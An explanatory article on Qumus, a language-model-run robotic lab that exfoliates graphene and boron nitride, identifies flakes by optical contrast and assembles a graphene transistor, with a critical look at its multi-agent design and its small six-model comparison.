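# Qumus, the AI-run robotic laboratory that made graphene and assembled a transistor

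## What is Qumus, and why is it hard to make devices from graphene?

Qumus is a robotic laboratory that makes devices out of crystals one or a few atoms thick. Large language models, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, control it. Sanfeng Wu's group at Princeton University built it with researchers at the University of Michigan, Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, and California State University, Northridge. They introduced it in a preprint on 18 May 2026. The hardware, which the team calls the minilab, is a compact workstation with two robotic arms, a motorized microscope, heated stages and a mechanism that peels crystals with adhesive tape. People supply the raw crystals and type requests in ordinary language.

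The team reported four demonstrations. When a user asked for graphene, which is a single layer of graphite, Qumus found no flakes in its records, so it peeled graphite and located a graphene flake under the microscope. In the second demonstration, the team erased those records and asked for a flake larger than 200 square micrometres. Qumus varied its settings from run to run and produced a flake of 245 square micrometres after five runs, according to Graphene-Info's *New embodied AI system realizes first AI-created graphene and graphene FET*. While making flakes of a second crystal, hexagonal boron nitride, it recovered from two errors, one of which a researcher caused deliberately by removing the chip. Finally, when asked for a "graphene transistor", it stacked flakes of the two materials on ready-made metal electrodes in about 90 minutes, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Run Robot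 Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices*.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it a role, instructions and a list of tools, which are commands the model can issue by writing them in a fixed format. The program carries out each command, such as a database search or a movement of a robotic arm, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Qumus has several agents. The lead agent, also named Qumus, plans the job and delegates parts of it to the others. According to The Quantum Insider, these handle project planning, laboratory monitoring, device design and physical processing.

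The team calls Qumus an AI experimentalist. Much of what a human experimentalist does in this field is slow manual work with objects too thin to handle directly.

### Graphene, boron nitride and stacks

Graphite is a stack of carbon sheets. Strong bonds hold the atoms of each sheet in a honeycomb pattern, but neighbouring sheets are held together only by van der Waals attraction, a weak force that acts between any two surfaces in close contact. Graphene is one such sheet. In 2004, *Electric Field Effect in Atomically Thin Carbon Films*, by Novoselov, Geim and colleagues, showed that graphene could exist alone, although physicists had long presumed that it would curl up into soot or tubes. The team peeled graphite repeatedly until some pieces were only a few atomic layers thick, including a few single layers, and obtained such films up to 10 micrometres across. This peeling is called exfoliation,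 and the small, thin pieces it leaves on a chip are called flakes.

The same method works on other layered crystals, and the resulting thin sheets, including graphene, are called two-dimensional (2D) materials. Graphene conducts electricity, molybdenum disulphide is a semiconductor, and others are magnets or superconductors. A single layer has two surfaces and no interior, so a crystal that is stable in bulk may corrode in air once thinned. Geim and Grigorieva (2013), in *Van der Waals heterostructures*, estimated that hundreds of layered materials cleave easily, but could confirm only a little over a dozen sheets as stable under ordinary conditions. Researchers handle air-sensitive materials in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with nitrogen or argon. The Qumus demonstrations used graphene and hexagonal boron nitride, which are both stable in air.

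Hexagonal boron nitride, or hBN, is an insulator with almost the same honeycomb structure as graphite, but with boron and nitrogen atoms in place of carbon. It is useful as a support because flaws in the surface beneath graphene affect the graphene itself. The usual support, silicon dioxide, is rough at the atomic scale and holds stray charges that scatter passing electrons. In *Boron nitride substrates for high quality graphene electronics*, Dean, Young and colleagues (2010) laid graphene on hBN instead and found the surface about three times smoother. In a single-layer sample, after they separated out the effect of stray charges, the mobility, a measure of how readily charge moves in an electric field, was about 60,000 square centimetres per volt-second, roughly three times the value on silicon dioxide. The comparison is a good one because some flakes lay partly on hBN and partly on the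 oxide beside it, and the part on hBN always performed better. For double-layer graphene, the gain was almost tenfold. Kenji Watanabe and Takashi Taniguchi of the National Institute for Materials Science grew the hBN crystals for that experiment and also supplied the hBN for Qumus.

Graphene on hBN is the simplest example of a stack, which consists of 2D flakes laid on one another and held together only by van der Waals attraction. Geim and Grigorieva compare the method to building with Lego. The builder chooses the sheets and their order, and can combine materials that would never grow together as one crystal. The angle between sheets also matters. Two graphene layers at a particular small twist become a superconductor. In *Advances and opportunities for automated robotic preparation of 2D materials*, Davari, Duong and colleagues (2026) trace this discovery and others to better ways of stacking.

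### A transistor with a graphene channel

In a field-effect transistor, current flows between two metal contacts through a strip of material called the channel. A third conductor, the gate, sits close to the channel, separated from it by an insulator. A voltage on the gate raises or lowers the current by pulling charge into the channel or pushing it out. An ordinary metal doesn't work as the channel, because the gate's field penetrates less than a nanometre and the metal already holds far more charge than the gate can add. A film of one to three carbon layers is thin enough to work. Novoselov and colleagues put such films on silicon coated with 300 nanometres of oxide, and calculated that 100 volts on the gate would add about 7 trillion charge carriers per square centimetre.

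Graphene makes a poor switch because it lacks a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have. Without one, the gate cannot empty the channel of carriers. The resistance of the 2004 devices changed by a factor of less than about 30 at room temperature. Molybdenum disulphide does have a gap, and Geim and Grigorieva cite transistors made of it whose current changes by a factor of more than 100 million. The basic test for any of these devices is a gate sweep, in which the experimenter varies the gate voltage and records the current. This shows whether the gate controls the current, while a photograph can show only whether the layers are in the right places. In graphene, the resistance rises to a sharp peak and then falls as the carriers change from positive to negative.

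### How a person builds a stack

The researcher first presses a crystal onto tape, then folds the tape and pulls it open several times to split the crystal into thinner and thinner pieces. Pressing the tape onto a silicon chip about a centimetre wide and peeling it off leaves flakes of varying thickness, with random shapes and positions. Better technique helps but doesn't eliminate chance. Davari and colleagues report one experiment in which the slowest peeling speed and an angle of 60 degrees gave the largest single-layer areas. They also describe a machine that precisely controlled temperature, speed, angle and pressure. After 33 runs, its builders concluded that the amount of crystal on the tape, the humidity of the room and dirt on the chip mattered just as much.

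The next step is to search the chip for flakes under an optical microscope. A single atomic layer is visible only because the chip has a thin coat of silicon dioxide, often 90 or 285 nanometres thick. Light reflected from the top and bottom of this coat interferes, and a flake lying on it slightly shifts the resulting colour. Thicker flakes shift it more, so an experienced person can judge thickness from colour, but scraps of tape adhesive can look nearly the same colour as a flake. A usable flake is typically 10 micrometres across on a chip 10 millimetres across (Masubuchi, Morimoto and colleagues, 2018, *Autonomous robotic searching and assembly of two-dimensional crystals*), so it covers a millionth of the area.

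The researcher picks the few flakes that suit the device from the hundreds a peel leaves. The graphene must have the right number of layers and be large enough to reach the contacts, and the hBN must be large enough to cover the graphene. If the twist between layers matters, the researcher also needs to know how each crystal is oriented, and may have to infer this from its straight edges. Many groups then plan the arrangement on a computer, shifting outlines of the flakes over one another until they fit.

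To lift a flake, the researcher uses a stamp, usually a small block of silicone rubber covered with a film of polycarbonate or a similar plastic. This method is called dry transfer because no liquid touches the flakes while they are being moved. The plastic softens at its glass transition, and the researcher warms or cools the stamp around that temperature to make it stick more or less strongly. The stamp picks up the top layer first, normally hBN, which then lifts the graphene beneath it by van der Waals attraction. Plastic leaves a residue on whatever it touches, but in this order it touches only the outer face of the stack, so the faces between the layers stay clean.

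The researcher must align the two flakes before each pick-up, watching through a microscope and moving the stamp with micromanipulators, aiming for an accuracy of about a micrometre. The surfaces must then be brought together gently, without rubbing. If the design calls for a twist, someone must also rotate the chip. The flake is then no longer where the operator remembers it, and Masubuchi and colleagues say that search times rise steeply. A mistake can tear a flake or leave it askew, and may also ruin the half-built stack.

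To release the stack, the researcher lowers the stamp onto the target, heats the plastic past its softening point and lifts the stamp away. The stack stays on the chip under a layer of melted plastic, which a solvent then washes off. The next step is to add metal contacts. Dean and colleagues made theirs with electron-beam lithography, in which a beam of electrons draws the pattern in a protective coating and metal fills the gaps. They then baked the devices at 340 °C for three and a half hours to remove residues. The alternative is to make the electrodes first and place the stack on top of them, as in the Qumus transistor.

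This work needs little equipment beyond a good microscope, a manipulator and access to a cleanroom, but it takes practice. Geim and Grigorieva wrote that "the fabrication takes months to master", though experienced researchers could then finish an elaborate structure within days. Thirteen years later, Davari and colleagues found that people, mostly graduate and undergraduate students, still did the vast majority of the work by hand. They also noted that other groups often consider a landmark device too laborious and risky to reproduce.

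### How long a tall stack takes

Masubuchi and colleagues put a number on the labour when they explained why they had built a stacking robot. Let A be the time to find one suitable flake, B the time to stack it, p the chance that any single transfer fails and N the number of layers. One attempt at the whole stack takes (A + B)N. It succeeds only if all N transfers succeed, which has a probability of (1 − p)^N, so on average the researcher needs 1/(1 − p)^N attempts. The expected time is therefore

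(A + B) × N × (1 − p)^(−N).

The paper estimates that a researcher would need about 120 hours to build a stack of 29 layers, the height its robot reached. It assumes that A and B take 20 minutes each and that each layer has a 6% chance of failure. A single attempt then takes 29 × 40 minutes, or a little over 19 hours. The chance of 29 successes in a row is 0.94 to the power 29, about 17%, so a researcher would need six attempts on average. That comes to 116 hours, which the paper rounds up. According to the paper, even these times and this failure rate may be optimistic for a well-trained person. Working in a glovebox would increase both times and the failure rate.

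Failed attempts account for most of the time. With a failure rate of 3% instead of 6%, the same stack would take 47 hours. The formula somewhat overestimates the time because it counts the full 19 hours for every failed attempt, even one in which the third flake tears. At the 6% failure rate, a researcher who started again at the first failure would need about 56 hours to make one sample, which is still longer than a working week.

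For two layers, graphene under hBN, the formula gives only about an hour and a half, and the compounding of failures hardly matters. Qumus assembled a stack of this size. A machine that builds such small stacks would mainly save people the months of training, the hours at the microscope and the repeated peeling to find a good flake.

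## How does the robot handle and find flakes a few atoms thick?

In the left half of the minilab, a tape mechanism peels crystals onto silicon chips. In the right half, a microscope scans the chips for flakes, and a polymer stamp later stacks the flakes into devices. Two robotic arms carry materials between the working stages and three storage tables.

*Qumus* (Shi, Zheng et al., 2026), the preprint that introduced the machine, describes a tape mechanism mounted on the arm of a 3D printer. Two motorized wheels feed out Scotch tape, position it, peel it and collect the used length. The stages have heaters and vacuum chucks, plates that grip a chip by suction so that the tape cannot pull it away. The microscope adjusts its magnification and focus automatically. One motorized stage beside it moves the chip and another moves the stamp, with the submicron precision that stacking needs.

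A language-model agent chooses an operation and its settings within permitted limits, and ordinary control software drives the motors. This physical work, which includes focusing and waiting for a stage to reach its temperature, takes up most of the time in a run.

### From crystal to searched chip

People prepare the supply of crystals by placing graphite or hBN on a strip of tape 19 millimetres wide and mounting the strip in the middle of a glass slide. A small QR code on one side of the slide identifies the material. An orange square on the other side helps the robotic arm pick up the slide.

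The robot has three stored workflows for peeling. One prepares tape freshly loaded with crystal, known in the field as the "mother tape", another exfoliates flakes onto a blank chip, and the last clears the stage. During exfoliation, the machine places the tape on the chip, leaves it there for a set time while heating and "massaging" it, and then peels it off at a set speed, leaving flakes behind.

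An arm then moves the chip to the stage under the microscope. The software finds the chip's bottom-left corner, scans the surface and records the position of each flake relative to that corner, so the machine can find the flake again when it builds a device. The chip then goes back into storage.

### What the four settings do

When the tape comes off, each crystal splits somewhere between the tape and the chip. A single layer stays behind only if the bottom sheet sticks to the chip while the sheet above it comes away with the tape. Qumus can adjust the temperature of the stage, the waiting time, the number of massages and the peeling speed, all of which might affect where the crystal splits.

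Heat does little to loosen the graphite itself, according to *Automated Tabletop Exfoliation and Identification of Monolayer Graphene Flakes* (Courtney, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2024). Neighbouring sheets of graphite bind with roughly 40 to 60 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Thermal energy supplies about 13.5 thousandths at room temperature and 25 thousandths at 127 °C, and the tape's backing melts before heat can supply enough energy to separate the sheets. Courtney and colleagues therefore assume that temperature acts mainly on the adhesive, a soft polymer that flows more easily when warm and so makes better contact with the crystals.

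Heat also improves the contact between crystal and chip. Huang, Sutter and colleagues (2015), in *Reliable Exfoliation of Large-Area High-Quality Flakes of Graphene*, cleaned the chip with an oxygen plasma and then heated it with the crystal in place. The yield and area of their graphene flakes rose more than fiftyfold. The review article *Graphene* attributes the benefit of heating to gas escaping from the gap beneath the crystal. It is unclear how much of the gain Qumus could expect, because the fiftyfold figure reflects cleaning and heating together, and the Qumus paper does not mention plasma cleaning.

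A longer wait gives the adhesive more time to flow, so waiting can partly substitute for heat. Massages presumably help in a similar way, by pressing the layers together. Shi and colleagues never define "massage", but they list contact force among a recipe's settings. *Autonomous robotic mechanical exfoliation of two-dimensional semiconductors combined with Bayesian optimization* (Yang, Idehara and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that also presses repeatedly before it lifts the flakes away.

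Peeling speed matters because the adhesive flows when pulled slowly and acts stiffer when pulled fast. Courtney and colleagues counted the free-standing single layers larger than 200 square micrometres that each peel produced. At 1 micrometre per second they found an average of 2.8 per square millimetre of graphite on the tape, compared with 1.1 at 1 centimetre per second. But the spread in yield between peels at the same settings was almost as large as the average yield, and speed explained only about 6% of the variation. Neither speed nor temperature had a clear effect on the area of individual flakes. Slow, hot peels also left more adhesive on the chip, which can get in the way of the stamp, and the slowest peels took more than 13 hours. The group settled on 100 micrometres per second at room temperature.

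The Qumus AI searches over temperature, time, massages and speed, but this list leaves out some influential settings. Yang and colleagues varied the type of tape, the number of times a robot folded it, the peeling speed and the number of transfers. They found that the type of tape and the folding mattered, with fewer folds leaving larger unbroken flakes. They worked with tungsten diselenide, a semiconductor, so the settings may rank differently for graphene. For graphene, the evidence that two of the four Qumus settings matter much is weak.

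### How the cameras track chips and tools

Two colour cameras point down at the bench, one over each half. The software uses their images to locate chips, tape, slides, stages and stamps before and after an arm moves. It relies on YOLOv8, a neural network that detects objects in a single pass over an image. A chip can lie at any angle and the arm has to line up with it, so the team used a version of YOLOv8 that traces outlines instead of drawing upright boxes. From each outline, the software calculates the object's centre, side lengths and angle. It ignores detections with a confidence score below 0.5.

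The network had already been trained to outline everyday objects using COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on pictures from their own cameras, including some with reflections or a robotic arm partly blocking the view. They used 261 images for the peeling side and 100 for the stacking side. Both totals include altered copies made to enlarge the dataset (augmentation), so there were fewer original photographs. So few images may be enough for a fixed bench with fixed cameras, but the paper gives no accuracy figure for this network, and another laboratory would probably have to retrain it.

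QR codes provide information that the network cannot get from an object's shape, such as which material a slide carries. They are also fixed points for measuring positions. The program works out which way a slide is facing by pairing its QR code with the orange square at the other end. It then merges the two camera views into one digital map of the bench, which the agents use to check whether a stage is free or a blank chip is available.

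### Why one layer of atoms is visible

A single layer of graphene lets through 97.7% of visible light, so it would go unnoticed without the interference that the chip's oxide coating produces. Blake, Hill and colleagues (2007), in *Making graphene visible*, modelled this effect and tested the model with 12 colour filters. They found that the flake slightly lengthens the light's path and absorbs some of the light. Without absorption, the model's results no longer resembled their measurements.

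They defined contrast as the fraction of reflected light that disappears when the flake is present:

C = (I_chip − I_flake) / I_chip

Here I_chip is the intensity of light reflected by the bare chip, and I_flake is the intensity reflected where the flake lies. The contrast reached about 12%, so if the bare chip reflects 100 units of light of a suitable colour, the area with graphene reflects 88. That is a large effect for a sheet 0.34 nanometres thick, but it depends on the thickness of the chip's oxide coat. Coats of about 90 and 280 nanometres work best in white or green light. On a 200-nanometre coat under white light, single layers were invisible, and the group could find only flakes thicker than ten layers. Even a change from 300 to 315 nanometres can weaken the contrast considerably.

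On a suitable chip, the contrast rises in distinct steps for one, two and three layers. A program can therefore estimate the number of layers from colour if it has been calibrated for that kind of chip and lighting.

### How the software finds a flake

Qumus finds flakes with fixed rules instead of a neural network. It first converts each microscope image from red, green and blue values to LAB colour, where L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. LAB suits the task because the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person.

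The program then looks for edges in each of the three channels using two operations, dilation and erosion. Dilation replaces each pixel with the highest value in a small window around it, and erosion replaces it with the lowest. The two results match on a uniform patch but differ at the border of a flake. Large windows pick up the faint edges of ultrathin graphene or hBN, while small windows draw sharper edges around thicker flakes and react less to dirt. The program combines the results and inverts them to divide the image into separate regions, each of which may be a flake.

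The program then corrects for uneven lighting, since a microscope rarely illuminates the whole field equally. It identifies the bare chip by comparing the larger regions with a preset background colour. It samples 2,000 random points on the bare chip and interpolates between them to estimate how an empty chip would look across the whole image. It then subtracts this estimate from the picture and adds the preset background colour everywhere.

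To classify a region, the program takes its average colour and calculates the distance to a set of benchmark colours learned from labelled examples:

d = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

The system gives each candidate flake the label of its nearest benchmark. For graphite, the labels are one layer, two layers, three layers, four or more layers, bulk crystal and debris. For hBN, they are thickness ranges in steps of 10 nanometres, up to 40 nanometres. Shi and colleagues report that a new material often needs fewer than five labelled images.

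Suppose that a flake lies in a dim corner of the picture. All the values in this table are invented.

| Colour | L | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset background | 50 | 20 | −15 |
| Benchmark for one layer | 47 | 20 | −17 |
| Benchmark for two layers | 44 | 20 | −19 |
| Bare chip around the flake, as photographed | 46 | 20 | −14 |
| Flake, as photographed | 43.5 | 20 | −16.5 |
| Flake, after the lighting correction | 47.5 | 20 | −17.5 |

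As photographed, the flake is 3.5 units from the one-layer benchmark and 2.5 from the two-layer benchmark, so the program would label it a double layer. The correction subtracts (46, 20, −14) and adds (50, 20, −15). The flake is then 0.7 units from the one-layer benchmark and 3.8 from the two-layer benchmark, so the label changes to a single layer.

This method assumes that a single layer always differs from the bare chip by the same amount, but Courtney and colleagues found that the difference depends on the chip's background colour. The oxide thickness varied within and between their silicon wafers, so they collected more than 200 pairs of colours, each from a single layer and the chip beside it. In the red channel of their images, the value for a single layer was 0.864 times the background value, minus 2.55. A single layer was therefore about 16 units darker than a background of 100, but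 19 units darker than a background of 120. Qumus shifts every background to the same colour, which would not remove such a discrepancy. This may not matter if all the chips come from one uniform batch. The Qumus paper does not give the oxide thickness.

Rules of this kind are easy to inspect and need few examples, but they fail more easily than neural networks. Davari and colleagues cite a comparison in which a method based on fixed thresholds failed when the image became about 20% darker, while a neural network still worked with less than half the light. The equalization step in Qumus should reduce that weakness. Yang and colleagues gave up a detector based on colour alone because it confused single layers with tape residue and needed manual adjustment whenever the lighting changed. They replaced it with a network trained on several hundred images, which detected more than 95% of single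 layers. *Zero-Shot Autonomous Microscopy for Scalable and Intelligent Characterization of 2D Materials* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that needs no such training. It combines ChatGPT with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, and picked out single layers of molybdenum disulphide with a reported accuracy of 99.7%. Shi and colleagues publish example images from their flake search but no error rate.

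### What colour establishes about thickness

Colour is fairly good evidence of thickness for thin graphene. In *An open-source robust machine learning platform for real-time detection and classification* (2023), few-layer graphene forms separate clusters of contrast values, one for each number of layers. Between 10 and 40 nanometres, hBN forms a practically continuous range of contrast values, which explains why a program would sort it into broad thickness bands. A band is usually precise enough for a protective cover. Graphene's thickness must be known more exactly, because one extra layer changes its electronic properties. According to *CLIFF* (2025), a paper on automated flake identification, one and two layers can look similar under the same imaging conditions.

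Raman spectroscopy would settle most doubtful cases. The instrument shines a laser on the flake and measures the small part of the scattered light that has changed colour by exchanging energy with vibrations of the atoms. In 2006, Ferrari, Meyer and colleagues, in *The Raman Fingerprint of Graphene*, compared these spectra with electron microscope images, in which the layers are directly visible at the folded edge of a sheet. For a single layer, the spectrum has a single, sharp 2D peak about four times as intense as the G peak. For a double layer, the 2D peak is broader and has four components, because the two sheets alter each other's electronic structure. Above about five layers, the spectrum looks almost the same as that of graphite. Another peak reveals defects in the crystal, which a colour image would not show.

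Atomic force microscopy measures height by running a fine tip on a flexible lever across the surface. It would be useful for hBN tens of nanometres thick, but it is less reliable for graphene because the tip interacts differently with carbon and with oxide. In *Anomalies in thickness measurements of graphene and few layer graphite crystals* (2008), Nemes-Incze, Osváth and colleagues changed the height reading of a flake by as much as 1 nanometre, about the thickness of three layers, just by changing how far the tip swung. With unsuitable settings, true single layers often measured about 1 nanometre. The researchers recommend choosing the settings carefully and checking the result with another method.

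Shi and colleagues report neither measurement. They check the labels with optical images at 100 times magnification, where the original search used 10. The closer images show cleaner edges and more even colour, but judging them still depends on colour and would repeat any error in the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues confirmed that their robot had made single layers of tungsten diselenide from the light the flakes emit under a laser, and single layers of molybdenum disulphide from their Raman spectrum. Researchers routinely identify graphene by colour, so the flakes that Qumus labelled as single layers probably are. A Raman spectrum would have confirmed this for the flake that Shi's team presents as the first graphene made by an AI.

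## How do language models plan and run an experiment, and does the choice of model matter?

Qumus plans and runs experiments through a lead agent and four sub-agents, which share three databases and a library of machine operations. The agents follow a pattern called ReAct, for "reasoning and acting", in which the model writes brief reasoning before each command. The lead agent can call a sub-agent the same way it calls any other tool. The team ran this system with six language models. All six could produce graphene on request, but the test was too small and too easy to rank them.

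### The lead agent and its four sub-agents

The lead agent interprets the user's request, writes a plan of three to ten steps, displays it on the user's screen and assigns the work. Each agent has standing instructions, called a prompt, that set its limits and the format of its reports.

The Lab Manager reports what is available. It looks up flakes, crystals and blank chips in the inventory, checks the instruments and consults the map from the overhead cameras, but it cannot move anything. The Project Manager searches published literature and the records of past experiments, including failed ones, and recommends settings. It can call another agent, the Physics Expert, for questions about materials or fabrication. The Device Expert designs stacks by choosing flakes and arranging them using numerical layout software.

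Only the Processing Agent operates the hardware. When it receives a job, it looks for a suitable stored workflow and runs it. If it finds none, it can build a new one. It then reports the settings it used and the outcome.

The sub-agents cannot message one another freely, so they share information through the lead agent or through records in the shared databases. Each message from the lead agent follows a template that covers the task, the data or physical result required, any constraints and what to send back. The sub-agent replies with its observations, new records, the status of the job and sometimes a recommended next step. The team chose this arrangement so a person can trace which agent delegated which task.

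*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) explains that central routing is common in systems with several agents because it makes the flow of data explicit and keeps the plan coherent. Central routing also seems to reduce the amplification of errors, though not prevent it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared groups of agents that worked independently with groups under a central orchestrator, among other arrangements. *SPD-RAG* (2026), which summarizes the results, reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold and centrally coordinated ones 4.4-fold.

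The drawback is that everything depends on the lead agent, or orchestrator. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced failures in four kinds of multi-agent software, including programs for coding and web browsing. The orchestrator caused most of them, and the agents that carried out individual steps caused 32.4%. None of these programs ran a laboratory, where jammed tape and dropped chips would cause additional failures.

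### What the three databases hold

A language model retains no information from one run to the next unless a program adds it back to the model's input. The databases store that information between runs.

The Materials Database is an inventory of crystals, chips, stamps, electrodes, flakes and finished devices, with their images. The Project Database describes the instruments, stores the workflows and logs each time the machine ran one. The Experiment Database records the user's session, each call from one agent to another, the agents' reasoning steps, the commands and the replies. The team describes the databases slightly differently in another passage, assigning the history of workflows to the Experiment Database and the goals and outcomes of projects to the Project Database.

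Links between the records matter more than the exact division, because they let a researcher trace a flake back to the crystal it came from, the peeling temperature and the step where the agent chose that temperature. A flake's entry points to its chip, photograph and coordinates, and the chip's entry points to a storage slot. Each logged run points to the workflow it followed, and each reply points to the command that produced it.

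### Atoms, molecules and assemblies

The team borrows names from chemistry for its three levels of machine operation. An atom is a single action, such as switching on a vacuum chuck or moving an arm to given coordinates. A molecule is a short sequence that completes one small job, such as lifting a chip from storage and placing it under the microscope. An assembly is a whole procedure, such as searching a chip, which uses four molecules in turn to fetch the chip, find its corner, scan it for flakes and put it back.

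People wrote the basic operations, and the AI can combine them into longer sequences but cannot invent a new kind of movement. The team says that the hardware runs only predefined workflows but also that the Processing Agent can generate new ones, which probably means that it can arrange the predefined operations in new ways. The agents' instructions discourage them from working one basic operation at a time when a higher-level workflow exists, unless the user asks for it. The team's list of skills includes one such workflow, called an assembly, for each of peeling, searching and stacking, so a request for graphene can run on two assemblies.

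The AI interprets the request, decides whether to use an existing flake or peel a new one, selects a crystal and a workflow, and sets the recipe, which for peeling means the four settings described earlier. When the results come back, it judges whether they satisfy the request and, if they don't, decides what to try next. Ordinary software handles the movements and the image analysis, so when an agent reports that it has found graphene, it is relying on the colour-matching program's label.

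Most robotic laboratories divide the work similarly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, attributes much of these laboratories' autonomy to schedulers, calibrated instruments and error-handling routines. Language models add a flexible interface, access to knowledge and the ability to compose plans.

An experiment in simulation suggests that ready-made operations help AI agents considerably. In *EmbodiedLab*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents 35 laboratory tasks, such as finding the concentration of an acid, and had them control a robotic arm themselves. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 41.4% of the tasks, and four of the seven succeeded in fewer than 9%. When the simulator executed every operation for the agents on five of the tasks, the success rates of three agents rose from at most 20% to at least 70%.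 None of the three improved when given the experimental method instead.

The Qumus agents work under the easier of these conditions, because they call for a peel or a scan and the control software carries it out. That was a sensible engineering choice, but it means that a successful run depends heavily on the quality of the operations that people wrote and provides little evidence that a language model can handle physical objects. Ready-made operations don't remove every difficulty, though. In about half of the strongest agents' failed runs in the simulation, the agent collected enough readings but then gave an inaccurate answer or left the experiment incomplete.

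### From "Can you give me a graphene flake?" to a report

The user types this request into a web page, which shows the agents' reasoning and commands in real time, alongside live video of the bench. The user can stop the run at any time.

The Lab Manager first searches the Materials Database for graphene. In the team's demonstration it found none, so the lead agent had to plan an experiment. For a new peel, the Lab Manager also needs to confirm that the bench has a slide of graphite, a blank chip, enough tape and an empty stage. The Project Manager can recommend a recipe from earlier runs or from the literature. The Device Expert isn't needed, because the user wants a single flake.

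The Processing Agent then calls the peeling assembly with the chosen settings, followed by the search assembly, which adds the flakes it finds to the database. If none of the new entries is a single layer, the lead agent must order another search or another peel. According to The Quantum Insider, Qumus kept peeling and searching until it had a graphene sample. When the experiment ends, the lead agent writes a summary for the user.

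The request is easy to plan for because any single layer will do, whatever its size or shape, and the necessary procedures already exist. The model mainly has to check the inventory before peeling, recognize that graphene comes from graphite, and keep going if the first chip has no suitable flake.

### Where the time goes

The team divided the time of one such run into reasoning, observation and execution. Execution, which means operating the machine, took the largest share. The time for reasoning and observation varied with the language model.

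OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the research, gives the total as 39 minutes and 32 seconds. The figure is plausible because the five runs in the later search for a larger flake took a little over four hours, an average of about 50 minutes each.

This division limits how much time a faster language model could save. Suppose the machine spends 32 minutes of a 40-minute run moving, heating or focusing. A model that reasoned and observed instantly would shorten the run by only a fifth, and one that worked twice as fast would save four minutes. A better model could save much more by choosing settings that make a second peel unnecessary.

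### Six models and seven measures

A software setting determines which language model the agents use, so the team could change the model and keep everything else the same. It compared versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model made five attempts, with the same prompts and the same request for a graphene flake.

The team then scored the models on seven measures and called the resulting profiles "personalities". In the table, a token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, typically a word or part of a word.

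| Measure | Definition | Type of score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Successful runs as a share of the five attempts | Calculated |
| Agent efficiency | 1 divided by the total time spent on reasoning and observation | Calculated |
| Token efficiency | 1 divided by the total number of tokens read and written | Calculated |
| Bias for action | Share of steps that operate the hardware or delegate an action | Calculated |
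| Caution | Share of steps that reason, observe, verify or check readiness before an action | Calculated |
| Protocol alignment | How closely the plan, the delegation and the order of work followed the prompts | Judged on a five-point scale |
| Report quality | Accuracy, completeness, clarity and usefulness of the final summary | Judged on a five-point scale |

For each calculated measure, the best model received a score of 5 and the others were scored relative to it. These scores depend on which models are compared. If scores are proportional, and model A uses 100,000 tokens while model B uses 200,000, A gets 5 and B gets 2.5. Adding a model C that uses 50,000 tokens would lower A to 2.5 and B to 1.25, although neither has changed. Relative scores also don't show whether a difference matters. A model with half the top score for agent efficiency could have taken an extra minute or an extra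 quarter of an hour.

Caution and bias for action are both shares of the same steps, so when one rises the other usually falls. Suppose one model makes four hardware calls and six checks, while another makes four calls and twelve checks. The first scores 40% on bias for action and 60% on caution, and the second scores 25% and 75%. The profile therefore presents two traits that largely reflect one difference, the number of checks. It also counts a higher share as better on both measures, which cannot be right if each rises at the expense of the other.

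The number of checks also affects the two efficiency scores. An agent's program normally sends the model the whole history of the run at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. A model that checks more often will therefore tend to score higher on caution and lower on three other measures, even if it produces the same flake.

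The two judged measures have a different weakness, which is that the team does not report using a second judge or hiding which model wrote which report. Protocol alignment also gives points for following the prompts, so a model that found a better order of work would lose points.

Models do have stable habits of this kind. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) analysed 1,530 runs in which AI agents used scientific software. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 87% of its output tokens for thinking, while MiniMax M3 used 11%. But these habits did not predict success, because the differences in thinking and narration between successful runs and other runs disappeared when the comparison was limited to the same model and field. The "personality" profiles may likewise describe how the models behave without showing which is the better experimentalist.

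### What five runs can establish

The Quantum Insider reports that all the models completed the experiment but differed in consistency and other traits. The models could differ in consistency, as the team defines it, only if at least one attempt failed.

Five attempts cannot establish that a model is reliable. Suppose that it succeeds every time. If its true success rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes is p⁵. The lowest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

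p⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.55.

A model that fails 45% of the time would still get a perfect score in one test out of twenty. To support a claim of at least 90% reliability at the same confidence, a model would need 29 successes in a row, which would take about 19 hours at 40 minutes per run.

Five attempts per model are also too few to separate most models. If two equally good models had eight successes in ten runs between them, the first would succeed in all five of its runs, and the second in three, about 22% of the time. When one model succeeds all five times, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference only if the other succeeds once or not at all.

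The crystals add more noise, because the yield of graphene varies greatly between peels even at identical settings, as Courtney and colleagues found. If a peel leaves a usable single layer half of the time, a run needs two peels on average. The average over five runs will typically differ from two by about 0.6 of a peel, and each extra peel adds steps, tokens and waiting time. A large gap in token use between two models would probably exceed this variation, but a gap of a quarter or a third could be due to one model having better graphite.

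*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison on simulated instruments. Each of its ten combinations of model and agent software also attempted every task five times, but there were 37 tasks, for a total of 185 runs per combination. Even then, statistical tests could distinguish only the top of the ranking from the bottom. The researchers hid each agent's identity from the grader and had a second grader recheck 207 runs.

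Cai and colleagues ran each model in its maker's own software, so they could not tell whether a difference came from the model or the software. The Qumus team avoided this problem by using the same software and prompts for every model. But a shared prompt may favor whichever model the developers used while writing it.

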